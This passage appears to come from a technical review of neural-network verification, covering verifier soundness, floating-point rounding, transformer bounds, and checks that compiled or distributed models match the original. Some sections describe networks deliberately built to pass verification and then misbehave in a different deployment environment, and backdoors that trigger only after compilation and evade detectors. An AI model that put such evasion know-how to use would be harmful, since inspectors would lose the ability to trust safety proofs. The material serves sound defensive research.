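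A guarantee of this kind depends on how the inputs arise. For example, the property that the max network's output is at most 0.9999 is false, but if both inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, only about one input pair in 5,000 violates it, and 1,000 random tests find no violation about 82% of the time. The risk is small for random inputs, but an attacker can choose the input (1, 1), so a safety case that must cover attackers cannot rely on the low probability.

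The competition's results do not separate these claims from proofs. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs and uses optimisation to look for their extremes. It returns "unknown" if the search is inconclusive. If the range it finds excludes a violation, it reports the property as proven, although the true range may be wider. Its author describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition counted 204 of them as proofs. Anyone who uses such a result has to find out which mode of the tool produced it.

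### Transformers and language models

The vision transformers in the competition are small by design, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. Transformers are hard to verify partly because their attention layers multiply together quantities that vary with the input, whereas the max network only multiplies such quantities by fixed weights.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the linear bounds for such products. Suppose that q and k both lie between 0 and 1. Their product is at most q and also at most k. The smaller of the two would be a better limit, but it isn't linear. However, one can write it with a ReLU and then apply the lower line from CROWN:

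```
q*k  <=  min(q, k)  =  q - ReLU(q - k)  <=  (1 - s)*q + s*k
```

The slope s again ranges from 0 to 1, and a verifier can search for the best value. If the rest of the network subtracts (q + k)/2 from the product, then using q or k alone gives an upper limit of 0.5, while s = 0.5 gives the exact answer, 0. The researchers tested their method on 1,400 tasks across ten small models that classify the sentiment of sentences, including TinyBERT. The method was more precise than the previous best on most tasks, but took longer. They describe transformer verification as still at "a very early stage".

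Attention also uses softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose two weights can each vary between 0.2 and 0.8, and both tokens carry the value 1. The weighted average is always 1, but separate limits on the weights only show that it lies between 0.4 and 1.6. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) note in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* that ordinary zonotopes handle softmax imprecisely. Calculating the limits of a more expressive kind of zonotope requires mixed-integer programming, which takes too long for large models, so they propose an optimisation method that avoids this step.

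The largest language model in this recent work is GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, more than 1,600 times as many as the competition's vision transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for proving that the model's highest-scoring next token stays the same when the vectors that represent the prompt change slightly. The method compares that token directly with the other top candidates, and rules out the rest of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens using a cruder limit on how fast scores can change. The tests use 50 samples for each size of change. Larger changes will need tighter bounds.

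This guarantee applies to a complete language model, but it is narrow. A small neighbourhood around a token's vector may not contain any other token's vector, in which case the guarantee covers no actual text except the original prompt. It also concerns only the next token. There are about 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations, and a property of a whole answer has to hold for every answer the model might produce.

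Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers, *ZonoGPT*, which proposes a form of zonotope for large GPT models. To reduce memory use, Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the calculation between two graphics processors. They computed bounds for a network with a single hidden layer and over a billion weights, using half as much memory on each processor. For branch and bound, however, they found that the slopes α take up more memory than the weights, because the verifier stores separate slopes for different neurons and cases. Splitting up the weights therefore doesn't solve the memory shortage for complete verification.

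For now, one practical option is to verify a small network that works alongside the language model. The safeNLP proposal suggests using verified classifiers as filters that screen a user's message before a larger system answers it. A proof can guarantee that the filter recognises every vector in a given box as, say, a request for medical advice, but the proof does not cover the language model's answer.

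## Why a proof may not hold for the program that runs

With the right slope for its lower line, a verifier can prove that the max network's output is never less than x1. The program that runs the network in float32 can violate this property. For the inputs from the earlier rounding example, x1 = 1 − 2⁻²⁴ and x2 = 2⁻²⁵, its output is 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) less than x1. The proof is correct for exact arithmetic, but the processor rounds x1 − x2 before it adds x2 back.

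The simpler property, that y is at most 1, still holds in float32. Rounding x1 − x2 can raise the sum above 1 by at most 2⁻²⁵. The next float32 number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, so the processor rounds such a sum back down to 1. The proofs of the two properties don't show which one will hold in float32.

### Rounding and the order of additions

A float32 number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ but not the one after that. If a program computes

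```
2^24 + 1 - 2^24
```

from left to right in float32, the first sum rounds back to 2²⁴ and the result is 0. In 64-bit arithmetic, which has 53 significant digits, the result is 1. With the order changed to 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, both formats give 1. The result of a floating-point sum therefore depends on the number format and on the order of the additions.

An ONNX file does not specify the order in which the terms of a sum are added, and a compiler may change that order when it fuses operators or picks the fastest kernel. The order can also change between two runs of the same program. A server that runs a language model usually groups requests from several users into a batch. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), kernels split long sums into different blocks for different batch sizes. The answer to one user's question can therefore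 depend on how many other people are using the service.

### Defining the deployed network

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) represents the theoretical network as a function f. The deployed network r also depends on an environment E, which includes the number format, the hardware, the software and the order of operations. If the order can vary between runs, r(x, E) is the set of all possible outputs for the input x.

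Suppose that a property requires the output to be at least 0 for every input in a set D. For the max network, this output could be y − x1. Verifiers usually prove the first of these statements, but users need the second:

```
theoretical:  for all x in D:   f(x) >= 0

deployed:     for all x in D that the number format can represent,
              and all z in r(x, E):   z >= 0
```

For the input at the start of this section, f(x) is exactly 0 and the only element of r(x, E) is −2⁻²⁴, so the theoretical statement is true and the deployed one is false. The reverse can also happen, because a theoretical output slightly below 0 may round to 0.

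Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it never declares a false statement about the theoretical network proven, and practically sound if it never does so for a statement about the deployed program. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not make it practically sound, because its proofs would still be about the theoretical network.

### Why correct bounds can miss the actual output

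Carefully built verifiers account for their own rounding. When they add two intervals, they round the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the resulting interval always contains the exact sum. However, it may not contain the sum that the deployed program computes.

On a calculator that keeps only two significant digits, the sum of 3, 3, 4 and 100 depends on the order of addition. A verifier that adds them in the order listed gets 6, 10 and 110. None of these needs rounding, so its interval for the sum contains only 110, which proves that the sum is at least 105. If the deployed program starts with 100 instead, it gets 103, which rounds to 100. Adding the other 3 and then the 4 also rounds back to 100 each time, so the program returns 100, which is below the proven bound.

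If the verifier had also started with 100, its interval would have grown to between 100 and 130, which contains both results. Szász and colleagues prove that, in general, intervals cover every output of the deployed network if the verifier adds in the order that produces the most extreme result. With any other order, it can miss an output for some numbers.

Finding the order of addition that gives the most extreme result is difficult. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and a neuron may add hundreds. Starting with the largest numbers does not always find that order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. CROWN and zonotopes do not help, because for a plain sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic or something very similar.

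### A test of ten verifier configurations

To show that the gap can be large, Szász and colleagues made altered versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. They added a calculation whose exact result is always the same but whose rounded result depends on the environment. Depending on the rounded result, the network either answers as before or gives wrong answers. The altered networks classify 98.11% of the test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others.

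One of these networks reacts to 32-bit arithmetic and one to 64-bit arithmetic. Three others, designed to be increasingly hard for verifiers, react to the order of additions. The researchers ran these three in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They then tested ten verifier configurations, including three versions of β-CROWN, on the networks. A configuration passed if it declared none of the first 100 test images robust.

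| What the network reacts to | Environments with 0.11% accuracy | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 1 of 2 formats | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Changing the batch size alone could change a network's accuracy. In PyTorch on a GPU, the "easy" network was 0.11% accurate on images processed one at a time and 98.11% accurate on images processed in batches of ten.

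No configuration was sound for every deployment. The last row is the weakest evidence, because the hardest network behaved normally in all eight environments, so the verifiers' answers were right for each of them. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list all the orders a complex environment might use, so a verifier should cover every one. The first row doesn't depend on this argument, because each configuration gave a wrong answer for a network that misbehaves in the format the verifier did not use, and both formats are common.

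These networks are built deliberately, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything like them. They matter most when an inspector does not trust the developer, who could hand over a network with a valid proof of safety and then deploy it in an environment where it behaves differently.

### Near ties in ordinary models

Compilation has much smaller effects on models that nobody has tampered with. Chen and colleagues compared original and compiled outputs for all 18 combinations of three image classifiers, three compilers and a CPU or GPU. The differences were all smaller than about a millionth, and the predicted label did not change for any of the 100 images sampled per model.

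In a larger comparison, with six unaltered models and full test sets, between 99.94% and 100% of the labels stayed the same. At the low end of that range, 6 labels in 10,000 change, and a random sample of 100 images would contain no changed labels about 94% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also searched for inputs whose label changes when a model is compiled. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest, so if the top two scores are 4.2000003 and 4.2000001, a tiny difference in rounding can reverse their order. They took the 100 most downloaded models they could find on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and used gradients to adjust images until the top two scores were almost equal. They then compiled each model without otherwise changing it, and for 31 of the models they found inputs whose label changed.

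They also replaced the less important pixels of these images with random values, and kept going as long as the label still changed in at least 80% of cases. In one example, they could replace more than 25,000 pixels. Large groups of similar inputs can therefore be affected, though images with so much noise are unlikely to occur by accident.

The search reveals little about how often compiled models fail in ordinary use, which the test sets measure better. Practically every classifier has near ties, because an image that changes gradually from a cat into a dog has to cross the boundary between the two labels somewhere. Close to that boundary, the original model scored the two labels almost equally, so its answer was not much more reliable than the compiled model's. Someone who can alter an image enough to reach the boundary can usually alter it a little more, so that both versions mislabel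 it.

If a robustness property holds only narrowly for the original model, the compiled model may violate it on some input, and one such input is enough to make the proof invalid for the compiled model. When the two models' outputs differ by about a millionth, a proof that the correct class leads by at least 0.01 would be much safer than a proof that it merely leads. But those differences were measured on sample inputs, and a proof needs a limit that holds for every input.

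The limit also has to hold for the model's particular weights. Chen and colleagues showed that a malicious developer can build a model in which a certain image pattern controls the output only after compilation. Four backdoor detectors found nothing suspicious in the models before compilation, so an inspector who expects an adversary should test the compiled program as well.

### Which counterexamples count

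Rounding also makes it harder to tell when a property is false. When the organisers of VNN-COMP run a network to check a reported counterexample, they get rounded numbers too. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. A property might therefore be true as written but false with the tolerance, so one tool could prove it, another could refute it, and both would count as correct.

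Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, under which a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted set. The organisers run the network on that input, using a CPU and a fixed version of ONNX Runtime (1.26.0). If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output only comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof lose none.

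On the max network, a tool checking that y is at most 1 could report the input (1, 0) as a violation. The output is exactly 1, which is within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, so the tool would get full points for a wrong answer. A tool that proved the property would also get full points. For the property that y is at least x1, a tool could report the input from the start of this section. If ONNX Runtime rounds in the usual way, its output violates the property even without the 10⁻⁴ allowance. A verifier that had correctly proven the property for the theoretical network would then lose 150 points.

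Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise for this reason. Their reference program computes in finite precision, whereas many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. With the software version fixed, everyone who repeats the check should get the same result, but another version or processor might give a different result in a borderline case. A rule with no tolerance would penalize tools for tiny differences in how they evaluate the network, while a looser one would allow the contradictory answers again.

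### Verifying the C code

One remedy is to verify the program instead of the graph. The tool onnx2c translates an ONNX file into C code, which specifies the order of the additions. A software verifier can then account for every rounding step.

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can miss errors that occur in floating point. SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU, computes x / (|x| + 1). A larger input always gives a larger output in exact arithmetic, but not in float32, where 15 gives 0.9375 and 15.000003 gives a smaller output, about 0.93749994.

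*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* presents NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 pieces of neural-network code with properties to verify. The researchers established beforehand, as far as possible, whether each property holds. They then gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per piece of code. On average, a verifier answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no conclusion on the rest. CBMC had the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 incorrect ones. ESBMC had 162 correct answers and no incorrect ones. Most of the errors were false alarms, but one verifier, PeSCo, reported ten unsafe programs as safe.

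The main drawback is poor scaling to larger networks. The average verifier solved 42% of the tasks with a single layer but less than 10% of those in any category of complete networks. ESBMC solved 16 of the 96 tasks on networks that encode logic puzzles. None of those 16 had more than eight variables, while VNN-COMP uses puzzles with up to 100. Newer versions of ESBMC have not improved steadily. The 2025 version solved 231 of the 912 tasks but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 without an error.

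The researchers also translated some VNN-COMP benchmarks into C and reran the known counterexamples. For 2 of 208 properties, none of the known counterexamples still worked. The researchers could not check the proofs this way, so they had to trust them.

A proof about C code is most useful for small devices that run that code. Networks that run on graphics processors use different kernels, which add numbers in a different order. Even on a small device, the proof depends on the C compiler preserving the order of additions in the source.

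### Including the rounding error in the proof

A proof can also leave enough room for the largest possible rounding error. For the max network, this takes only a few lines. The program rounds twice, once when it computes x1 − x2 and once when it adds the two hidden values. Each step changes the result by at most 2⁻²⁵. The deployed network therefore satisfies

```
y >= x1 - 2^-24
```

and the input at the start of this section shows that no smaller allowance would be enough.

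Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for image classifiers and other networks. His method starts from a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the lead of the winning class can shrink as the input changes. If the winner leads by 0.5, L is 2 and the input can move by at most ε = 0.2, the lead can shrink by at most 0.4, so the label stays the same. For the deployed network, the remaining 0.1 also has to cover the rounding errors:

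```
exact arithmetic:   lead - L*ε > 0
floating point:     lead - L*ε - E1 - E2 > 0
```

E1 bounds the rounding error at the original input, and E2 bounds it at every input within distance ε. The proof needs both because the Lipschitz constant L applies only to the theoretical network. E1 bounds the difference between the computed and exact leads at the original input, L bounds how much the exact lead can change between the original and changed inputs, and E2 bounds the difference between the exact and computed leads at the changed input. The deployed network has no useful Lipschitz constant of its own because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

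To calculate E1 and E2, Murray uses a standard result about sums of n products. In whatever order the program adds them, the relative rounding error is at most

```
(1 + u)^n - 1
```

times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32. (A tiny extra term covers results close to zero.) For 3,072 inputs, this factor is about 0.00018. Because the limit holds for every order, it avoids the problem in the calculator example.

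Murray also tested whether ignoring rounding leads to false certificates in practice. He used a certifier that other researchers had formally verified and that computes with exact fractions. For three ordinary image classifiers and the usual values of ε, he found no false certificates caused by rounding. He then altered the weights to make the rounding errors much larger, which barely affected accuracy. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, but for 24 of them he found a nearby image that the program classified differently. For CIFAR-10, 370 of the certificates (7.9%) were false. His own method rejects all of these false certificates.

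However, it certifies fewer inputs. The table gives the share of test inputs certified as robust in float32. The last column uses extra measurements from running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic.

| Task | Exact arithmetic | With rounding errors | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
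| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

CIFAR-10 lost the most because its inputs are large compared with the permitted change ε, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. A network for handwritten characters with the same architecture lost only about one percentage point. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing. At that precision, the factor above is about 3.5 for 3,072 inputs, so the possible error exceeds the sum.

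Each certificate takes a few milliseconds, but the method is limited to fairly simple networks. Murray tested networks with ReLUs and ordinary layers of at most 1,024 neurons, and the theory does not cover functions such as softmax, whose computation adds its own rounding errors. He checked the theory with Rocq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, but did not check the Python code that issues the certificates. Each certificate also applies to only one set of weights, so if a compiler folds constants together, someone has to certify the new constants or prove separately that the two versions agree.

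### Fixed-point arithmetic

Like the networks of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem of order by storing every number as a whole number of equal steps. Sums are exact in any order, provided that no result exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Products need more digits, but a program can add them at full length and round once at the end. Each neuron then adds a rounding error of at most half a step, which a verifier can easily account for.

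Fixed-point arithmetic also works for trained networks, because it rounds the weights themselves. With steps of 1/256, a weight of 0.01 becomes 3/256, or about 0.0117. The verifier can work with the rounded weights, so rounding does not weaken the proof, but the network may become less accurate. Smaller steps reduce this loss but need more bits or cover a smaller range of numbers.

Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practically sound verification but do not test it. Most large models run in floating point, so their developers would have to convert them to fixed point and check that they still work well enough.

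### Kernels with a fixed order

Developers can instead keep floating-point numbers and make the kernels always add in the same order. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a way to do this for language models. According to Willison (2025), the company found that the models' answers vary mainly because the batch size changes. Many people had blamed parallel threads that add to the same number in whatever order they finish, but the company found that a typical run of a language model contains no such additions.

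The company therefore wrote kernels that use the same order for every batch size. They replace the usual kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and a step that rescales each layer's values. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Zhu, 2025) reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers with the usual kernels and one answer with the new ones. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, have since built on the new kernels.

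Fixed-order kernels are slower because they cannot always use the fastest way of splitting up a sum. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) puts the overhead at about 34%. Morph sells a model for editing code and advertises its consistency, so the figure deserves some caution. The overhead probably also varies with the model and the hardware.

Once the order is fixed, the deployed network gives one output for each input, but it still computes a different function from the theoretical network. To prove something about the deployed network, a verifier has to use the same order, number format and rounding as the kernels. Szász and colleagues say that bound propagation would then be practically sound. The proof would hold only for that environment, and would have to be redone if a new graphics processor or kernel version changed the order.

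## Checking that compilation preserved the network

A new compiler version can change the graph as well as the order of additions, and repeating a safety proof after every such change would be expensive. An alternative is to prove the property once, for the original graph f, and then show that the compiled graph g computes the same function:

```
for all x:  g(x) = f(x)
```

An unsafe network can pass this check, since its compiled version may be a perfect copy. But the check is often much easier than a safety proof, because it does not require working out what the network does.

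### Why comparing is easier than verifying

In the constant-folding example, the compiler replaced two operators with one. With letters in place of the numbers, three steps of algebra connect the two versions:

```
((w*x + b) - m) / sqrt(v)
   =  (w*x + (b - m)) / sqrt(v)
   =  (w*x) / sqrt(v)  +  (b - m) / sqrt(v)
   =  (w / sqrt(v)) * x  +  (b - m) / sqrt(v)
```

Each step holds for all real numbers, as long as v is positive. The argument doesn't depend on the values of the weights, so it applies to every network that contains this pattern. For a particular model, a checker only has to confirm that the compiler calculated the new constants (here 0.1 and 0.2) correctly.

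ReLUs are much easier to handle when comparing two graphs than in a safety proof. If both graphs pass the same number to a ReLU, they get the same number back, whether or not that number is positive. A comparison of two copies of an aircraft network with 300 ReLUs can therefore match the ReLUs one by one, without going through the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

This works only if the graphs have a similar structure. Comparing two arbitrary networks, like checking a circuit against its network, can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. Even a small change may need its own rule. If someone replaces r2 in the max network with ReLU(x2 − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x2) + 0.5, a checker can accept the change only if it has the rule ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. But compilers mostly use a limited set of rewrites, so developers can give the checker a rule for each.

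Comparing graphs is also easier than comparing finished code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* cites a study in which software verifiers could not prove that different matrix multiplication algorithms are equivalent for tensors larger than 10 × 10 × 10. A graph represents a matrix multiplication of any size as a single node.

### Testing compilers

The usual way to look for compiler bugs is differential testing, which runs the same model in two ways and compares the outputs. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mentions two tools for this. NNSmith (2023) generates a wide variety of models to test. PolyJuice generates graphs that look different but should compute the same function, so a difference in their outputs can reveal a bug.

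Even a correct compiler can change a network's outputs slightly because of rounding. A tester therefore has to choose a tolerance, and one loose enough to avoid false alarms may also hide real bugs.

*AutoParallel* (2026), which presents a tool for dividing training among many processors, shows how large normal variation can be. The developers trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for 1,000 steps with their tool and again with an existing training program. Over the last 100 steps, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) differed by 0.80% on average. Two runs of the existing program, with the model divided differently in each, differed by 0.82%. The similarity is good evidence against a serious bug, but a bug that changed the loss by 0.3% could easily go unnoticed.

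Such bugs are common. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports 79 bugs related to dividing up models, drawn from the records of three training systems. Many cause no crash or error message. Developers and users discussed one of them, which scaled the loss incorrectly in Nvidia's Megatron-LM, for months before tracking it down.

### Proving the rewrite rules

Compiler developers can also prove in advance that a rewrite rule never changes the result. *TensorRight* (2025) does this for rules from the XLA compiler. The proof should cover tensors of every size, because a rule that works for one size may fail for another.

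*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2. One program cuts a matrix into pieces that are 512 columns wide, and another cuts it into three equal pieces. The results are the same if the matrix has 1,536 columns, but with 1,000 columns the first program would produce two pieces and the second three. A rule that treats the two programs as equivalent is therefore correct only if it includes a condition on the matrix's shape.

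Tensors can have infinitely many sizes, but a proof can often reduce the sizes that need checking to a few small ones. Lu and colleagues prove such a theorem for whole graphs. It relies on the fact that most operators use the same formula for every output value and change only the positions they read from. In a simple case, output i depends on input p·i + q, for some fixed p and q. The inputs used for i = 0 and i = 1 determine p and q, and therefore the position read for every i. If two graphs agree on these first few outputs for all possible input values, they agree on tensors of any size.

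The small tensors still have to be large enough to show what each operator does. The sum of a single number is the number itself, so a graph that left out the addition would look correct with one number but not with two. Some operators, such as one that picks out the k largest values, do not have this regular structure and need separate treatment.

A proven rule is safe for every network, but the compiler's code may still contain a mistake. The compiler might apply the rule to a matrix with the wrong number of columns, or make a change that no proven rule covers.

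### Checking one compilation at a time

Translation validation avoids this problem by comparing the graph that goes into a particular compilation with the graph that comes out, regardless of how the compiler works. If a bug changes the function the network computes, the proof that the two graphs are equivalent fails, whatever caused the bug. But developers have to repeat the check for every compilation.

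Recent work has focused on models that are too large for one processor. The max network shows what can go wrong. Suppose that processor A handles the first hidden value and processor B the second. With letters for the weights, they compute:

```
A:     yA = c * ReLU(a1*x1 + a2*x2)
B:     yB = d * ReLU(b1*x1 + b2*x2)
both:  y  = yA + yB
```

The last line is an "all-reduce", in which the processors exchange their partial results and add them up. If a bug removes this step, processor A continues with only its own partial result, yA. For the input (0.75, 0.25), yA is 0.5, but the sum should be 0.75. The tensor still has the right shape, so no error message appears.

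TrainVerify, the tool by Lu and colleagues, compares the graph for one processor with the graph for all of them. It needs a record of which processor holds which part of each tensor. The tool replaces all the numbers with symbols and uses Z3, an SMT solver, to prove that the parts always combine into the original tensor. In the example, Z3 would have to prove that yA + yB equals the original y, which is true for any weights.

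A formula for an entire language model would be too long for Z3, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into short stages. For each stage, it proves that matching inputs produce matching outputs. The outputs of one stage are the inputs of the next, so together the proofs cover the whole model, and many can run in parallel. The tool also shrinks the tensors to the smallest sizes that the theorem allows.

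Lu and colleagues used TrainVerify to check complete training steps, including calculating gradients and updating weights. For DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, this took 9 hours on a machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory. That is short compared with weeks of training. They also recreated 14 real bugs, and TrainVerify caught them all.

It also found new faults in nnScaler. In one case, the plan split a text among several processors but gave each of them the start of the table of word positions, so each processor treated its part as the beginning of the text.

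### A faster check without a solver

Zulkifli and colleagues consider an SMT solver unnecessarily heavy for this task, because large parts of the two graphs are identical. Their tool, Scalify, uses an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions into classes and merges two classes when a rule shows their members are equal. In the folding example, the outputs of the two versions would start in separate classes, and the three algebra steps would merge them, completing the proof. If a model has many identical layers, Scalify analyses one of them and reuses the result.

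One of the bugs they recreated came from Amazon's software for running language models on its own chips. The program rearranged a tensor incorrectly after the attention step. A small matrix shows why such a mistake is hard to see:

```
original     reshaped to 3 x 2     transposed
1 2 3        1 2                   1 4
4 5 6        3 4                   2 5
             5 6                   3 6
```

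Both results have three rows and two columns, so checking their shapes would not tell them apart. Scalify tracks where each dimension came from and reports operators whose inputs match the original graph but whose outputs do not. This often points to the faulty line. If an all-reduce is missing, however, Scalify can only point to a later operator that uses the incomplete tensor, and the developer has to work out the cause.

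Scalify detected 17 of 19 recreated bugs; the other two arose outside the step that compiles the graph. It also found five new bugs in Amazon's software. The table compares its run times with those of TrainVerify on the Llama 3 family of language models.

| Parameters | TrainVerify | Scalify |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.2 hours | 48 seconds |
| 70 billion | 2.4 hours | 1 min 40 s |
| 405 billion | 8.0 hours | 2 min 37 s |

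Scalify ran on a much smaller computer than TrainVerify, with six cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, but it had an easier task. Its graphs covered only running the model on 32 processor cores, while TrainVerify's largest plan covered training on 8,192 graphics processors. Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days for the largest of these models, but Lu and colleagues report 8 hours in their conference paper.

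Scalify is sound but not complete, so it may fail to verify a correct graph if it lacks a rule it needs. Its soundness depends on its rules, which the developers wrote by hand. An incorrect rule could merge two unequal classes and let a bug through. Proving individual rules correct, as in TensorRight, could reduce this risk.

### Comparing separately written programs

Sometimes neither graph was compiled from the other. Researchers often publish a model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, while companies run it with vLLM, a program built for speed. Different people wrote the two versions, so there is no list of rewrites that turns one into the other.

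Zhan and colleagues built a tool, Emerge, that finds the rules itself. It runs both programs on the same input and looks for intermediate tensors with nearly equal values, using a tolerance of 0.01 by default. It then guesses a general rule that would explain the match and, if possible, proves it with an SMT solver. But vLLM computes attention in a fused kernel that the solver cannot analyse, so Emerge tests the rule for this kernel on random inputs instead.

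Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems that developers confirmed. But when it finds two programs equivalent, the equivalence is not proven if any of the rules it used has only passed random tests. Emerge lists how it checked each rule, so users can see which ones these are.

### What a matching graph can still hide

Emerge gets its graphs from TorchDynamo, and TrainVerify gets them from nnScaler. A mistake made while capturing the original program can therefore affect both graphs being compared. For example, if a tool drops the max network's check for negative inputs before it creates either graph, the two graphs will match even though both lack the check.

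Developers also change some calculations on purpose. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. In training, the choice is often limited to parts on certain machines to reduce communication between them, so the distributed program differs from the original. TrainVerify lets the user replace such a shortcut with the exact calculation before comparing the programs. This helps to find other bugs, but the proof doesn't cover the shortcut that runs in training.

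TrainVerify treats all numbers as exact and does not examine the kernels. A kernel that multiplies matrices incorrectly would go undetected, because the graph contains only the operator's name.

### What an operator means

Even the name can be ambiguous. ReLU has a simple definition for real numbers, but a program could compute it in either of these ways:

```
relu_a(z):  return z if z > 0 else 0
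relu_b(z):  return 0 if z <= 0 else z
```

`relu_a` and `relu_b` agree on every real number. If z is NaN, both comparisons are false, so `relu_a` returns 0 and `relu_b` returns NaN. `relu_a` would therefore turn a failed calculation earlier in the network into an ordinary-looking number. A graph that contains only the word `Relu` does not show whether the program returns 0 or NaN in this case.

ONNX makes the problem harder because its operators come in numbered versions, and each model specifies which versions it uses. A verifier and a runtime have to support the same versions and interpret them the same way.

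An ONNX working group is formally defining a subset of the operators for systems that need certification. Developers could use these definitions to prove or test that a kernel does what the standard requires. Until the definitions are available, the developers of each tool have to interpret the operators themselves.

### One definition for running and proving

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, try to avoid the problem by using a single graph for everything. Their framework is written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a program for checking mathematical proofs. A developer defines a network in a style similar to PyTorch, and TorchLean turns it into a graph in which every operator has an exact mathematical meaning. TorchLean can then evaluate this graph with different kinds of number. For the max network, three of them would give:

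```
real numbers:  (1 - 2^-24, 2^-25)   ->  1 - 2^-24
float32:       (1 - 2^-24, 2^-25)   ->  1 - 2^-23
intervals:     ([0, 1], [0, 1])     ->  [0, 2]
```

The same graph can be evaluated with real numbers for theorems, with float32 to show the effects of rounding, and with intervals to get bounds for a proof. Nobody has to export it to another format and risk changing its meaning.

Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are fast, but its proof checker cannot verify claims about them. TorchLean therefore includes IEEE32Exec, a model of float32 written in Lean that reproduces the format bit for bit, including special values such as NaN. George and colleagues prove that its basic operations round correctly as long as no number overflows. But in one experiment with a neural controller, a step that took about 0.015 seconds in Python took about 1,212 seconds with IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times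 as long.

TorchLean can also independently check another verifier's proof. A program such as α,β-CROWN records its bounds in a certificate, and Lean recalculates the individual steps on the shared graph.

This approach still performs far worse than ordinary verifiers. TorchLean's own version of CROWN proved 6 of 30 robustness properties for a small handwritten-digit network. An external program found strong enough bounds for 13, but these do not count as proofs until Lean checks them. Even the 6 proofs require some trust in Lean's fast built-in arithmetic, which the calculations used.

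A user of TorchLean also has to trust several things outside the proofs:

- Lean's proof checker, which is small and widely used
- the translation of any model imported from PyTorch or ONNX
- the match between IEEE32Exec and the float32 arithmetic of the actual processor
- the CUDA kernels that run the network on Nvidia's graphics processors

The kernels are probably the largest gap, since a big model cannot run without them. TorchLean states what each kernel should compute, but so far developers can only test whether it does. George and colleagues present this as a deliberate choice and list these assumptions, so an inspector can more easily see which ones still need evidence.

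### Leaving room for the difference

With the right pieces, a proof about the original graph can apply to the program that runs. Suppose that a verifier has proven that f(x) is at most 1, and that the output p(x) of the compiled program never differs from f(x) by more than ε. Then:

```
p(x)  <=  f(x) + ε  <=  1 + ε
```

The program's output may exceed the original limit by ε, so to show that it never exceeds 1, the verifier has to prove that f(x) is at most 1 − ε. This is impossible for the max network at any positive ε, because the network's output reaches 1 at the input (1, 0). An engineer would have to accept a slightly higher limit or study the program's rounding directly. For a classifier, the proof has to show that the highest score leads by more than 2ε, because that score could fall by ε while the second-highest rises by ε.

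If the original and compiled graphs are equivalent over the real numbers, the compiler's rewrites add nothing to ε, and only the compiled program's rounding errors remain. For the max network in float32, these errors are at most 2⁻²⁴.

If a compiler does change the function, ε has to include the effect of that change. One example is the trained network whose bottom-left weight of −0.04 became 0 in a low-precision format. The outputs before and after compilation differ by 0.03 for the input (0.75, 0.25) and by 0.01 for (0.25, 0.75). Someone who tested only these inputs might conclude that ε is 0.03, but at (1, 1) the difference is 0.04.

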